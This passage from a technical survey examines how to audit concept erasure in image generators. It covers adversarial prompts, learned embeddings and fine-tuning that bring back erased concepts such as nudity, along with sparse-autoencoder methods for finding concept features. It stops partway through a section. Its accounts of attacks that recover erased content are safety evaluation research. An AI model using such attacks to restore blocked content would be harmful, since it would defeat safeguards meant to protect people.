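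Some of the trade-off comes from inefficient training and isn't inherent in erasure. Komaei Koma and colleagues note that most random starting noise never leads to the unwanted concept, so standard erasure makes many updates where there is nothing to erase. They used a detector to find the starting noise that still produced nudity and concentrated training on it. With ESD, the share of images in which nudity returned under new seeds fell from 7% to 2%, and image quality improved slightly. With another eraser, EAP, it fell from 25% to 10%, but image quality got worse. SalUn, the most robust of the unmodified methods at 1%, also had the worst image quality.

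### Why one test doesn't predict the next

The tests rank the methods in different orders, so they don't all measure the same underlying quantity. UCE did worst against learned embeddings, better than both versions of ESD when noise was added, and best after training on other pictures. RECE let the concept through in 7.2% of images under adversarial prompts and 58.2% with a learned embedding. After further training, MACE still kept out the objects it had erased but not the celebrities, so even on a single test, results for one kind of concept don't carry over to another.

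What each test leaves in place can explain the differences. A text search still has to go through the cross-attention layers, where many of the edits are. Starting from an unfinished image skips the early steps, in which an edited model would have steered the image away from the concept. Extra noise can carry sampling past the point where this steering normally happens, and fine-tuning can undo the edit itself. Training an eraser against one of these attacks protects it against that attack and perhaps similar ones. Receler was trained against adversarial prompts, but inverted noise still brought the concept back in 94.4% of images.

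Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several kinds of test. They treat avoidance and destruction as tendencies because Task Vector and STEREO look destructive under a text search but less so when given a picture to complete. A single successful test shows that the concept can still be obtained by that method, but an untried method might recover it even if every test fails.

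## Finding the features that stand for a concept

Every recovery test leaves some route untried, so auditors also look for the erased concept in the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder's features can help, but training doesn't label them. Cywiński and Deja trained two dictionaries of 20,480 features each for SAeUron, their feature-based eraser, and still had to find out which features, if any, responded to cats. An auditor has to choose what to train the dictionary on, match its features to the concept, and judge how far to trust the match.

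### Training a dictionary on a generator

An SAE usually covers a single layer. To choose one, Cywiński and Deja switched off the cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5 one at a time and looked at the resulting images. Switching off block up.1.1 damaged objects the most, and switching off the next block, up.1.2, almost removed the style, so they trained one SAE on each. Objects were still visible with up.1.1 off, so other layers must also help to draw them, and an SAE for up.1.1 covers only part of what the model uses.

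The generator was a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on the 20 objects and 50 styles of UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for concept erasure. Cywiński and Deja took 80 one-sentence prompts for each object and used each one without a style and then with each of the 50 styles, for a total of 81,600 prompts. They recorded vectors at all 50 denoising steps. At one image per prompt, this gives about a billion vectors for each dictionary. The SAE processes each vector as a separate example, with no information about its position in the picture. It reconstructs each vector from 32 features on average, and tends to use more features for the centre of the picture than for the background. Training on one graphics card took 28 hours for the object dictionary and 59 hours for the style dictionary.

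These dictionaries suit an auditor who already has a list of concepts. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi wanted to know what a generator represents in general, so they used 1.5 million captions from a large web collection. They also trained a separate SAE for each of three blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the start, middle and end of denoising.

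### How features change during denoising

Tinaz and colleagues labelled each feature with the objects that an automatic segmentation tool found where the feature was active. They then used the features at an intermediate step to predict where each noun in a prompt would appear in the finished picture. They scored each prediction by dividing the overlap between the predicted and actual outlines by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

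The score was already about 0.26 at the first step, when the model's own estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable. This early signal is only a rough layout, but it lets an auditor find traces of an object long before the object is visible. The score had mostly levelled off by the middle of the process.

An image's style is set later in denoising than its objects and layout. When Tinaz and colleagues strengthened the features for a bee, a book or a dog in one quarter of the picture during the first 40% of denoising, the object appeared there. Strengthening style-related features in the same period changed lines and edges but not the artistic style. In the middle of the process, similar changes gave pictures a cartoon look or a sandy texture without changing the layout. Cywiński and Deja also found that style became easier to read from the features after about the 30th step.

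An auditor has to examine features at several generation steps, and a label that fits a feature at one step may not fit it at another. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that a feature from an early step, which they had labelled "books", responds to book-like shapes rather than to books.

### Matching features to a concept

To find the features for a concept, Cywiński and Deja generated one set of images that show it and another set that don't. At each denoising step, they worked out what share of the dictionary's total activity belongs to feature $i$ in each set. The feature's score is the difference between the two shares:

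$$S_i=\frac{m_i^{+}}{M^{+}}-\frac{m_i^{-}}{M^{-}}$$

Here $m_i^{+}$ is the feature's mean strength on images that show the concept, and $M^{+}$ is the sum of these means over all features in the dictionary. $m_i^{-}$ and $M^{-}$ are the same quantities for the other images. A tiny constant added to each total prevents division by zero. Suppose a feature has a mean strength of 0.6 on cat images, where the means of all features add up to 12. Its share is $0.6/12=0.05$. On the other images its mean is 0.03 out of a total of 10, a share of 0.003, so its score is $0.05-0.003=0.047$.

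Dividing by the totals keeps features that are active on all kinds of images from scoring well. For example, a feature for sharp edges might average 1.2 out of a total of 12 on cats and 1.0 out of a total of 10 elsewhere. Its mean is higher on cats, but its share is 0.1 in both sets, so it scores zero.

For styles, Cywiński and Deja set the threshold for choosing a feature so high that only one passed at each step. For objects, they tuned it separately, and 1.9 features passed on average.

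They tested the match by giving the chosen features to a simple classifier, which labelled each image by comparing it with its five nearest neighbours. The features came from the model's prediction without the prompt, so the prompt's text couldn't reveal the object. The classifier named the object accurately at most steps, but it also did far better than chance with the same number of randomly chosen features. Information about an object is evidently spread widely through the dictionary, so a feature's usefulness in predicting cats is weak evidence that it stands for cats. The matched control for any such claim is an equal number of random features.

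Looking at where a feature is active gives a better idea of what it represents. The features chosen for butterflies were active on the butterfly whatever the style of the picture. For rabbits, Cywiński and Deja showed GPT-4o pictures with the active regions marked, and its descriptions mentioned faces, eyes and ears. Such a feature may be inactive when a rabbit has its back turned, so an auditor should test it on unusual views before taking inactivity to mean that there is no rabbit.

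Another score comes from *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares prompts that differ only in the concept. This makes it less likely that a feature for the setting will be mistaken for a feature for the concept. The score is a feature's mean strength multiplied by the share of steps at which it is among the most active. A feature with a mean strength of 0.6 scores 0.48 if it is among the most active at 40 of 50 steps, and 0.12 if it is at only 10. This favours features that persist, but it could miss one that matters only while the model sets the layout.

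PEAK then fine-tunes the generator to suppress the chosen features. An auditor shouldn't check the resulting model with the same dictionary used in training, because the training directly targeted that measurement.

### Concepts split over many features

SAE training does not require one feature per concept. A dictionary may divide "flowers" into separate features for petals, stems and several kinds of blossom, which is called feature splitting. After an edit, the top-scoring feature could stop activating while the others stay active, and an auditor who checks only that feature would miss them.

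Nudity gives an extreme case. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, report that SAeUron had to suppress 205 features to bring the number of exposed body parts in a test set down from 743 to 18. SAEmnesia is their attempt to gather each concept into one feature. It starts from an ordinary SAE, assigns each concept the feature with the highest score, and continues training with an added loss:

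$$\mathcal L_{\text{CA}}=-\log\sigma(v_{i_c})$$

Here $v_{i_c}$ is the assigned feature's value before TopK, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps that value to a number between 0 and 1. The loss applies whenever the prompt names the concept, and it falls as the assigned feature becomes more active. Another term penalises activity in general, which discourages the other features from responding too.

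For flowers, the highest score in the dictionary rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. A classifier that used only the assigned feature did nearly as well as one that used all the features. SAEmnesia also has fewer settings to tune. It searches only 7 suppression strengths per concept, while SAeUron searched 210 combinations of 7 strengths and 30 possible numbers of features.

Nudity was less completely gathered into a single feature. Suppressing one feature left 47 exposed body parts, more than SAeUron left, but suppressing two left only 9. Cassano and colleagues had trained on two prompts, "naked man" and "naked woman", so what a developer would call one concept was two in the training data. They add that nudity was rare in that data, which may also have weakened the link between the concept and its features.

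On UnlearnCanvas objects, SAEmnesia averaged 91.5% over three measures: whether the erased object was gone, whether other objects survived, and whether styles survived. SAeUron averaged 82.3% in the same comparison, but its results vary between papers, so the gap is uncertain. Its designers reported an average of 83.7%, while the figures for SAeUron in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) average 90.0%, which would leave SAEmnesia only 1.5 points ahead.

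### Features shared between concepts

One feature may also respond to several concepts, and the score may not show it. UnlearnCanvas has 20 objects, so an auditor looking for a cat feature compares cats with 19 other objects. Suppose a feature averages 0.6 on cats, 0.6 on dogs and zero on everything else. If every object has the same number of images, the feature's mean over the other objects is $0.6/19$, or about 0.03, as in the worked example above. A feature with a score of 0.047 can therefore respond equally to cats and dogs. If an edit removed cats and left dogs alone, this feature would still be active on dogs, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the edit had failed.

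Cats and dogs share features in these dictionaries. They had the same most active feature at 10 denoising steps in SAeUron's dictionary, and at the same number in the main version of SAEmnesia's. Two variants eliminated the overlap, but they averaged only 79.9% and 85.5% on the benchmark. Cassano and colleagues separate object features from style features during training, but don't separate the features of different objects from each other.

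Kim and colleagues designed SAEParate for this problem. For each image and step, they average the feature strengths over all positions, giving more weight to positions whose attention goes to the concept's word. They scale the average to length 1 and call it $u_i$. The dot product of two such vectors measures how similar the examples are, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\tau}$$

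$\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities react to differences in similarity. A second loss averages $-\log p_{ij}$ over the other examples $j$ of the same concept as example $i$, then averages the results over all examples $i$ in the training batch. This loss falls when cat examples resemble each other more than they resemble dog examples. Kim and colleagues also add a hidden layer to the encoder, because a single linear step couldn't separate the concepts well enough. In a smaller training run, erased objects disappeared 58.1% of the time without either change, 83.8% with the new loss alone, and 95.6% with both the loss and the hidden layer. With a plain average over all positions instead of the attention weighting, the rate was only 79.4%, presumably because the background then counted as part of the object.

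In a comparison of selected objects, no two still shared a chosen feature. The benefit was large when Kim and colleagues erased a combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style, while trying to keep other dogs and other cartoons. SAEParate averaged 94.5% on this task, compared with 56.9% for SAeUron and 51.6% for an adapted SAEmnesia. The difference was even larger when several objects were erased one after another. After five, the SAeUron model kept 5.0% of what it should have kept, and the SAEParate model kept 87.7%. Closely related concepts are still difficult to separate. When Kim and colleagues erased golden retrievers, 77.2% of images of other breeds remained recognisable, which is well above SAeUron's 33.1% but still a substantial loss.

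The separation has drawbacks for auditors. SAEParate left 21.7% of the variation in the activations unreconstructed, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE trained the same way. The encoder's hidden layer also makes the features harder to interpret, because it can compute a sharper distinction between cats and dogs than the generator represents. A clean separation in the dictionary would then come partly from the encoder.

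Features that work well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may not work well on newer generators. Kim and colleagues also tried both dictionaries on a transformer, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo. SAEParate removed the target object in 71.7% of cases and SAeUron in 43.3%, but SAEParate preserved other objects less well (60.3% against 70.8%). The erasure rates are approximate because the classifiers used to measure them were trained on the older model's images. Another test, which doesn't use those classifiers, assigns each example to the nearest concept average. With SAEParate, it was right for every example on the older U-Net but only about half on the transformer.

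### What the dictionary leaves out

The loss term meant to revive dead features doesn't always work. Cywiński and Deja counted a feature as dead if none of the last 10 million training vectors had activated it. They still had some dead features in their object dictionary, though none in their style dictionary. A dead feature is inactive in every model, so an auditor has to exclude it before treating inactivity as a sign of removal.

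The dictionary may also lack a feature for the concept because its training images never showed it. Cywiński and Deja trained one SAE on 25 of the 50 styles and tried to erase all of them. The erased style became unrecognisable in 99.8% of images for the styles the SAE had seen, but in 51.0% for the other 25. Kim and colleagues raised the figure for unseen styles to 72.6%. An auditor looking for a protected character should therefore make sure that the character appeared in the SAE's training images.

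The two SAeUron dictionaries fail to reconstruct 18.1% and 19.8% of the variation in the activations. These figures measure only the size of the remainder, which could be noise or could contain part of the concept. When SAeUron suppresses a feature, it adds the remainder back unchanged, so anything in it still reaches the next layer. An auditor who examines only the features therefore can't rule out that the concept survives in the remainder.

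### Locating a concept and steering with it

SAeUron and SAEmnesia use features both to find a concept and to suppress it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested these uses separately in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* and found that features work much better for finding a concept than for suppressing it.

SAeUron's negative multipliers for objects are often large, such as −20 or −30. Cassano and colleagues recorded the activations with and without this steering. With a typical multiplier, 27.6% of the individual values fell outside the range the generator normally produces. The lengths of the vectors changed even more. They were normally around 100, but steering raised some to 1,000, and 51.3% fell outside the usual distribution of lengths. Later layers had never received such input in training, so the pictures often contained grey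 blobs or broke up into meaningless texture.

The paper's alternative to steering is replacement, which uses the features only to find the object. It marks each position where any of the concept's features is stronger than its average, together with the immediate neighbours. It then overwrites each marked activation with one from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same image. For example, the activations for a horse in a field are replaced with copies of those for the field, so every value comes from the generator itself. The table compares steering with replacement for four dictionaries, in percent. G-SAE is another dictionary trained with labels, and the last row uses an SAE for SDXL Turbo, a faster generator. An artifact is a visible defect, as judged by a vision-language model.

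| Dictionary | Values out of range after steering | Artifacts, steering | Artifacts, replacement | Object gone, steering | Object gone, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6 | 57.0 | 16.3 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0 | 49.8 | 15.5 | 94.7 | 91.4 |
| G-SAE | 18.8 | 43.1 | 22.5 | 78.1 | 94.0 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7 | 61.0 | 8.0 | 13.9 | 14.4 |

Without any erasure, the artifact rate was 1% to 2%. Replacement therefore removes most of the damage and usually erases about as well as steering. The benchmark doesn't detect the damage, because an erasure counts as a success whenever the classifier can't find a horse, even if the image shows a grey blob. On SDXL Turbo, the low artifact rate is little evidence of clean erasure, because the object remained in most of the images.

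The difference was even larger in human ratings than in the vision-language model's ratings. In a set of 150 images, 18 annotators found artifacts in 90.7% of those steered with SAEmnesia and 10.0% of those with replacement, while the model's figures were 39.5% and 14.0%. When annotators compared pairs and had a preference, they chose replacement 95.5% of the time. But they called both images bad in about a fifth of all judgments, so replacement is far from a complete solution. It reduced artifacts only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs and made no difference for humans.

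Replacement didn't make erasure clearly more robust either. After a search for adversarial prompts, replacement with SAeUron's dictionary left the object unrecognisable in 28.3% of images, compared with 34.2% for steering. With SAEmnesia's dictionary, the figures were 56.2% and 57.5%. The object probably came back less often than these figures imply. Cywiński and Deja point out that when nothing takes the object's place, the classifier's guess is nearly random, and the attack counts as successful if that guess is the erased object. In their test, the CLIP similarity between the images and the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240 after successful attacks.

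The evidence that features locate concepts well is mostly indirect. Maps show the marked area tightening around the object as denoising proceeds, and replacement succeeds in removing the object. But when Cassano and colleagues replaced only the marked positions and not their neighbours in a control experiment, the object disappeared in 49.1% of images instead of 85.4%. The features were weak or inactive at the neighbouring positions, yet the activations there apparently held enough information for later layers to redraw the object. For an auditor, a weak or inactive feature at one position is therefore poor evidence that the position holds no information about the object.

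### Whether simpler detectors work better

An auditor who only wants to know whether a known concept is present doesn't need a dictionary. A linear probe learns a weight for each number in the activation $h$ and estimates the probability of the concept as $\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$. A mean difference is simpler still. It subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it,

$$w=\bar h_{c}-\bar h_{\neg c}$$

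and measures how far a new activation points in that direction. Both methods use the whole activation, including the fifth or so that SAeUron's dictionaries fail to reconstruct. An SAE doesn't save labelling either, since SAeUron's score requires the same two sets of images. The score is itself a kind of mean difference, taken one feature at a time after the strengths have been converted to shares.

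There is little direct evidence from image generators on which approach detects concepts better. The classifier tests for SAeUron and SAEmnesia compare chosen features with random ones and with the whole dictionary. Kim and colleagues' study uses probes to compare two SAEs, and finds that SAEParate needs only one or two features per concept, while SAeUron needs more and still does worse. None of these tests includes a probe on the raw activations, so they can't show whether the dictionary improves detection.

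AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares SAEs with simple baselines at detecting concepts in language models and steering with them. According to a summary by Cassano and colleagues, SAEs did significantly worse than even basic methods, and dictionaries trained with labels beat those trained without them on both tasks. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they cite AxBench as showing that SAEs are excellent detectors, which is hard to reconcile with that summary. The result may not carry over to image generators, because language models process text in a single stream of layers and have no denoising steps. Still, it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that an SAE is the better detector.

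The results for image models are consistent with this, since the improvements came from adding labels. SAEmnesia's added loss trains the assigned feature to be active when the prompt names the concept, which is half of what a linear probe learns. Its success may be due more to this supervision than to the sparse dictionary.

SAEs are more useful than probes when the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for. A probe for nudity gives one number, and the auditor can't tell from it whether skin, a pose or a bedroom produced it. An SAE can break the activation into features that a person can inspect, and some of these may represent related concepts that nobody had listed. For a named concept, it makes sense to run one probe on the activations and another on the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the second probe also detects the concept, the SAE's features are missing some of it.

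## Comparing features before and after erasure

An auditor who has found the features for a concept can measure them in the original model and then in the edited one. Shi and colleagues based their audit, SAE-Audit, on this comparison and applied it to thirteen concepts and six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first four of its five stages involve only measurement and require white-box access to both models. The last stage involves adding features back to try to restore the concept.

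### Paired prompts and eligible images

SAE-Audit isolates a concept with pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same sentence with a dog. For nudity, the second prompt puts the woman in a dress. For Van Gogh, it asks for a realist oil painting of the same wheat fields. Each concept has five kinds of scene, with four pairs each. Both models generate images for every pair from the same ten seeds, which gives 200 cases per concept. Three kinds of scene are for finding features, one is for tuning and one is for testing.

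Comparing a cat prompt with a dog prompt excludes features that respond equally to both. SAeUron's score could wrongly count such features as cat features. But the comparison identifies only features that distinguish cats from dogs. It misses features for fur, which the model also needs to generate a cat, and it can include features that also respond to tigers.

A case has to pass three checks, each based on a detector's score:

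1. The original model draws the concept when the prompt names it.
2. The original model doesn't draw it for the partner prompt.
3. The edited model doesn't draw it when the prompt names it.

If only the last check fails, the erasure failed under an ordinary prompt, which is clear without looking inside the model. This happened in 21% of all cases. For example, after SPEED erased bicycles, the edited model still drew one in 85% of the cases that passed the first two checks. Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough eligible cases for an audit.

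The checks also make the edits look more thorough than they are. The ESD-x model still drew a cat in 63 of the 171 cases that passed the first two checks, and SAE-Audit measured features only in the other 108. The cat features are probably weaker in those cases than across all prompts. (Some of the 63 may not contain a visible cat, because the cutoff was a detector score of only about 0.003.)

### Choosing the layers

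Shi and colleagues recorded activations at 38 blocks of the U-Net, at every fifth denoising step, and averaged them over the picture. For each case, let $\delta_\ell$ be the average activation at block $\ell$ with the concept's prompt minus the average with the partner prompt, and let $\bar h_\ell^{-}$ be the average with the partner prompt. They ranked the blocks in two ways, using only the original model:

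$$\text{contrast}(\ell)=\frac{\lVert \mathbb E[\delta_\ell]\rVert_2}{\lVert \operatorname{Std}[\delta_\ell]\rVert_2},\qquad \text{rel}(\ell)=\frac{\lVert \mathbb E[\delta_\ell]\rVert_2}{\mathbb E\lVert \bar h_\ell^{-}\rVert_2}$$

Blocks rank higher by contrast when the concept has a consistent effect across prompts and seeds, and higher by relative size when the effect is large compared with the usual activation. Suppose the mean difference at one block has length 2, with a spread of 1 and a usual activation of length 100. Its contrast score is 2 and its relative score is 0.02. Another block with a mean difference of length 5, a spread of 5 and a usual activation of length 50 has a contrast score of 1 and a relative score of 0.1. The first block therefore ranks higher by contrast, and the second ranks higher by relative size.

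They ran the audit once with the top three blocks from each ranking. The two selections differed for all 67 combinations and had no blocks in common for 11 of them. For styles, the contrast selection always included the first residual block, while the relative selection always included two blocks in the second half of the network. Whether an audit reports that a style's features weakened therefore depends on which blocks the auditor examined. Neither ranking can identify a block that became important only after the edit.

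### Specificity and persistence

For each selected block, Shi and colleagues trained a Top-K SAE on the original model's activations, with $K=32$ and four times as many features as the activation has numbers. They then froze it and used it to encode both models' activations. Each feature's strength is an average over sampled positions and denoising steps. Subtracting its strength on the dog prompt from its strength on the cat prompt gives the contrast $d$ for that case. With $\mu_N$ for the mean contrast in the original model and $\mu_E$ for the mean in the edited model, the concept specificity $A$ and the persistence $R$ of feature $i$ are

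$$A_i=\frac{|\mu_{N,i}|}{\operatorname{Std}[d_{N,i}]+\epsilon},\qquad R_i=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\mu_{N,i})\,\mu_{E,i}}{|\mu_{N,i}|+\epsilon},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $A$ is high when the original model's contrast is large and consistent. $R$ is the share of that contrast that remains after erasure. The clipping sets it to 0 if the contrast has reversed and to 1 if it has grown.

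Suppose a feature's mean contrast in the original model is 0.80, with a spread of 0.40 across cases. Its specificity $A$ is $0.80/0.40=2.0$. If the mean contrast after erasure is 0.08, its persistence $R$ is $0.08/0.80=0.10$. The suppressed score $A(1-R)$ is then $2.0\times0.90=1.8$, and the persisting score $AR$ is $2.0\times0.10=0.2$. The audit keeps the ten features with the highest suppressed scores in each block, or thirty in all. Keeping several features also allows for a concept that is split across them. The audit separately ranks features by persisting score to get a comparison set.

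The same value of $R$ can arise in different ways. The table shows three invented features, with their average strengths on cat and dog prompts.

| Feature | Original model: cat, dog | Edited model: cat, dog | Contrast before and after | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.18, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.82 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.90 | −0.80, −0.80 | 1.00 |

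Feature 1 responds much less to cat prompts after the edit. Feature 2 still responds as strongly to cat prompts, but now responds almost as strongly to dog prompts, and the score does not distinguish this change from Feature 1's. Feature 3 is a dog feature that qualifies because $A$ does not depend on the sign of the contrast. It would persist even if the edited model drew a rabbit whenever the prompt asked for a cat. An auditor should therefore look at the four strengths behind each score.

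Averaging can also hide rare failures. If a feature kept its full contrast of 0.80 in 8 of 80 cases and had none in the other 72, its mean contrast would be 0.08 and its persistence would again be 0.10. Unlike $R$, $A$ accounts for the spread between cases.

To see whether the weakening carried over to new scenes, Shi and colleagues measured how well the selected features separated the two kinds of prompt there. They used the AUROC, the probability that a feature ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For features selected by the contrast ranking, the AUROC averaged 0.75 in the original model and 0.55 in the edited ones. The weakening carried over, but the audit had picked these features because they weakened, so other features in the edited models might still separate cats from dogs. In one early block, the selected features scored only 0.51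 before erasure, so a score near chance afterwards is not evidence of weakening there.

### Why the dictionary comes from the original model

Using the same frozen dictionary for the original and edited models makes their features comparable. If each model had its own separately trained dictionary, feature 12 might stand for whiskers in one and grass in the other. With a shared dictionary, any change in a feature's strength has to come from the activations. It is better to train the dictionary on the original model, because training needs examples of the concept and the edited model seldom generates it. A shared dictionary also lets an auditor take a feature's value from the original model and add it to the edited one.

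An edit may move the concept to new directions rather than remove it. Suppose an edit rotates the direction for wheels until it is perpendicular to the old one. The wheel feature would drop to zero, even if later layers had also changed and could use the new direction to draw a wheel. The information about wheels would be in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

The dictionaries seem to fit the edited models less well. On new scenes, they explained 51% of the variation in the original model's activations and 45% in the edited models', with a largest gap of 22 percentage points. This could be because concepts were relocated or because the edited models produce different pictures.

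The dictionaries also generalised poorly within the original model. At the middle attention block, they explained 81% of the variation in held-out activations from the training scenes but only 39% on new scenes. Shi and colleagues' settings allow at most about 205,000 training vectors per dictionary, all from scenes for one concept, while SAeUron's dictionaries were trained on about a billion. A dictionary could therefore fail to measure a concept even if the concept's representation had not moved.

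Five of the six audited methods edited only cross-attention, which seems to make relocation less likely. The self-attention and residual layers keep their old weights, so they would still respond to the old directions. ESD-u changed 218 modules outside cross-attention, which leaves more room for a concept to move. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that SAEs trained on a base diffusion language model worked nearly as well on its instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at the deepest layer. This is only mildly reassuring, because instruction tuning doesn't try to remove a concept. Training a linear probe on the edited model's activations would be a more direct test. If the probe could distinguish cat prompts from dog prompts on new scenes while the frozen features could not, the dictionary would be missing some difference between them.

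### Training a dictionary on the edited model

Ellement's *Evaluating Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 University of Toronto course project, took the opposite approach. Ellement used ESD to erase cats from one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Van Gogh from another, then trained an SAE on each edited model. To get a direction for each animal, he averaged the feature strengths for each group of prompts and subtracted the average for generic prompts. He then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

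All eight similarities were higher in the model without cats. The similarity between cat and dog rose from 0.68 to 0.83, between cat and tiger from 0.93 to 0.97, and between dog and "animal" from 0.59 to 0.87. Ellement concluded that erasing cats had blurred the differences between animals. That would fit the damage to related concepts that other researchers have found in images, but the comparison can't establish it, because the "before" figures come from the model without Van Gogh rather than the original model. They were also encoded with a different SAE, so some or all of the rise could come from differences between the two SAEs.

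The SAEs were also weak. When Ellement passed activations through one during generation, a prompt for a dog produced blobs of fur, eyes and paws. Ellement gives the layer's width as 2,048 numbers, while Shi and colleagues list the same layer at 1,280. The project is best taken as a small trial of an idea, and Ellement calls it an initial case study.

A dictionary trained on the edited model could still reveal directions that a frozen one lacks. To compare the two dictionaries feature by feature, an auditor would have to match their features. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Suppression or Deletion*, using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one to one to minimize the total mismatch. However, the algorithm assigns a feature a partner even when it has no real counterpart.

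### Training one dictionary on both models

Researchers who compare language models often use a crosscoder, an SAE that learns one dictionary from two models at once. In the version that *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes, each model has its own encoder and decoder but both share the feature strengths $z$:

$$z=\operatorname{BatchTopK}\!\left(\tfrac12\left(W_e^{N}h_N+W_e^{E}h_E\right)\right),\qquad \hat h_N=W_d^{N}z,\qquad \hat h_E=W_d^{E}z$$

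Here $h_N$ and $h_E$ are the two models' activations on the same input, and BatchTopK limits the number of active features over a whole batch of examples. Each feature has a direction $d_i^N$ in the original model and $d_i^E$ in the edited one. Their relative length,

$$\frac{\lVert d_i^{N}\rVert_2}{\lVert d_i^{N}\rVert_2+\lVert d_i^{E}\rVert_2},$$

is near 1 for a feature that only the original model uses and near 0.5 for one that both use equally. The angle between the two directions provides the information that a frozen dictionary lacks. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses angles to separate features that training redirected from those it preserved, amplified or weakened. Applied to an image generator, the same method could distinguish a cat feature that had moved from one that had faded.

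Nobody appears to have published a crosscoder comparison of an image generator before and after erasure. The closest work on generators, *SharedSAE* (2026), trains one dictionary across the blocks and denoising steps of a single U-Net. An unrelated paper with the same name, *SharedSAE* (2026), covers several language models and notes that the first dictionaries shared between models were built for vision and multimodal systems.

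Crosscoders may also be poorly suited to studying erasure. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that the standard form is insensitive to narrow fine-tuning, and erasing one concept is very narrow fine-tuning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) finds that the standard form favours shared features over features specific to one model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that the older sparsity penalty can also cause the opposite error, making shared features look specific to one model.

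### Giving both models the same input

A crosscoder needs both models' activations on the same input, but two image generators that start from the same noise have different inputs after the first denoising step, because each continues from its own output. By the middle of denoising, the original model's latent may contain a partly formed cat while the edited model's contains an empty sidewalk. Cat features would then be weak in the edited model partly because its latent contains no cat, regardless of how the edit affected the layer the auditor is measuring.

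Shi and colleagues tested how much this matters for cats erased with UCE. At each step they gave both models the original model's latent, the same step number and the same encoded prompt. The features they had already selected were still much weaker in the edited model, with a median persistence of 0.10, 0.03 and 0.13 at the three blocks. The different pictures therefore can't explain most of the weakening in these features.

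However, a new ranking with identical inputs selected mostly different features. The two top-ten lists shared 2, 2 and 4 features at the three blocks, or 8 of the 52 distinct features across both lists (an overlap of 0.154). UCE still weakened some cat features under the new method, but an auditor shouldn't treat such a list as a stable description of what the edit changed. The check covers only one concept and one eraser. UCE acts directly on the response to the prompt, so features weakened by ESD-u might not stay weak with identical inputs.

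### What a weakened or persisting feature shows

A weakened feature shows that a layer no longer distinguishes the two prompts along one of the original model's directions. Removal would have this effect, but suppression can too. UCE only changes what the word "cat" maps to, so features that depend on the word should weaken, as they did. But other concepts erased with UCE mostly came back when Lu and colleagues used a learned embedding, so it is hard to treat a weakened feature as a sign of removal.

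Broad damage can also weaken features. A change that affects both prompts equally cancels out in the contrast, but a general loss of detail could shrink the contrasts for every animal. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) addresses a similar problem by comparing changes in the target's internal representations with changes in matched examples that the model was supposed to keep. For erased cats, an auditor could measure persistence on pairs such as horses and cows. If those features had weakened as much as the cat features, the result would be little evidence of an effect specific to cats.

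A feature that persists after erasure can be stronger evidence. If it is as strong on cat prompts as before, it doesn't respond to other animals, and the edited model draws no cat, then some information about cats still reaches that layer and the edit must block it later. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies this in a small model that outputs which attributes an input has. With the encoder fixed, training the model to stop outputting an attribute changes only the decoder and its offsets, so the internal representation stays the same. In an image generator, though, these edits don't change the text encoder, so the surviving information may be only a trace of the word "cat", which may not be enough to draw a cat.

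Neither measurement shows that the model uses the feature to draw the concept. Jang and colleagues checked this in their classifiers by switching off the features they had selected for a class. Accuracy on that class fell by 83 to 99 percentage points, while accuracy on the other classes changed by less than one. Shi and colleagues warn that features chosen by their score can destroy the concept when added to the original model. They designed a test that adds each feature on its own and keeps only those that move the image toward the concept, but they did not use it for their main results.

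## Restoring a concept by adding features back

An edit that removes cats from the pictures may also weaken cat features that play no part in drawing a cat. The last stage of SAE-Audit tests whether the weakened features matter by restoring their lost strength and checking whether a cat appears. Shi and colleagues keep the edited model's weights, the prompt and the starting noise unchanged, and add a fixed vector to the activations at three blocks while the model generates an image.

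Jang and colleagues had already tried something similar with image classifiers. They took feature values from the original classifier's response to the same image that the edited classifier was labelling, and multiplied the difference by ten. Values from the same image can reveal the answer. Shi and colleagues instead compute one vector per block from the scenes used to find the features and use it for every test prompt and seed, so it can't contain information about a particular test image.

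### From thirty features to one vector per block

In each of the three blocks, the audit gives each of the ten selected weakened features a value equal to its mean contrast between cat and dog prompts in the original model. Every other feature in the dictionary gets zero. Let $\pi$ be this list of values for one block, and $\beta$ the strength of the intervention.

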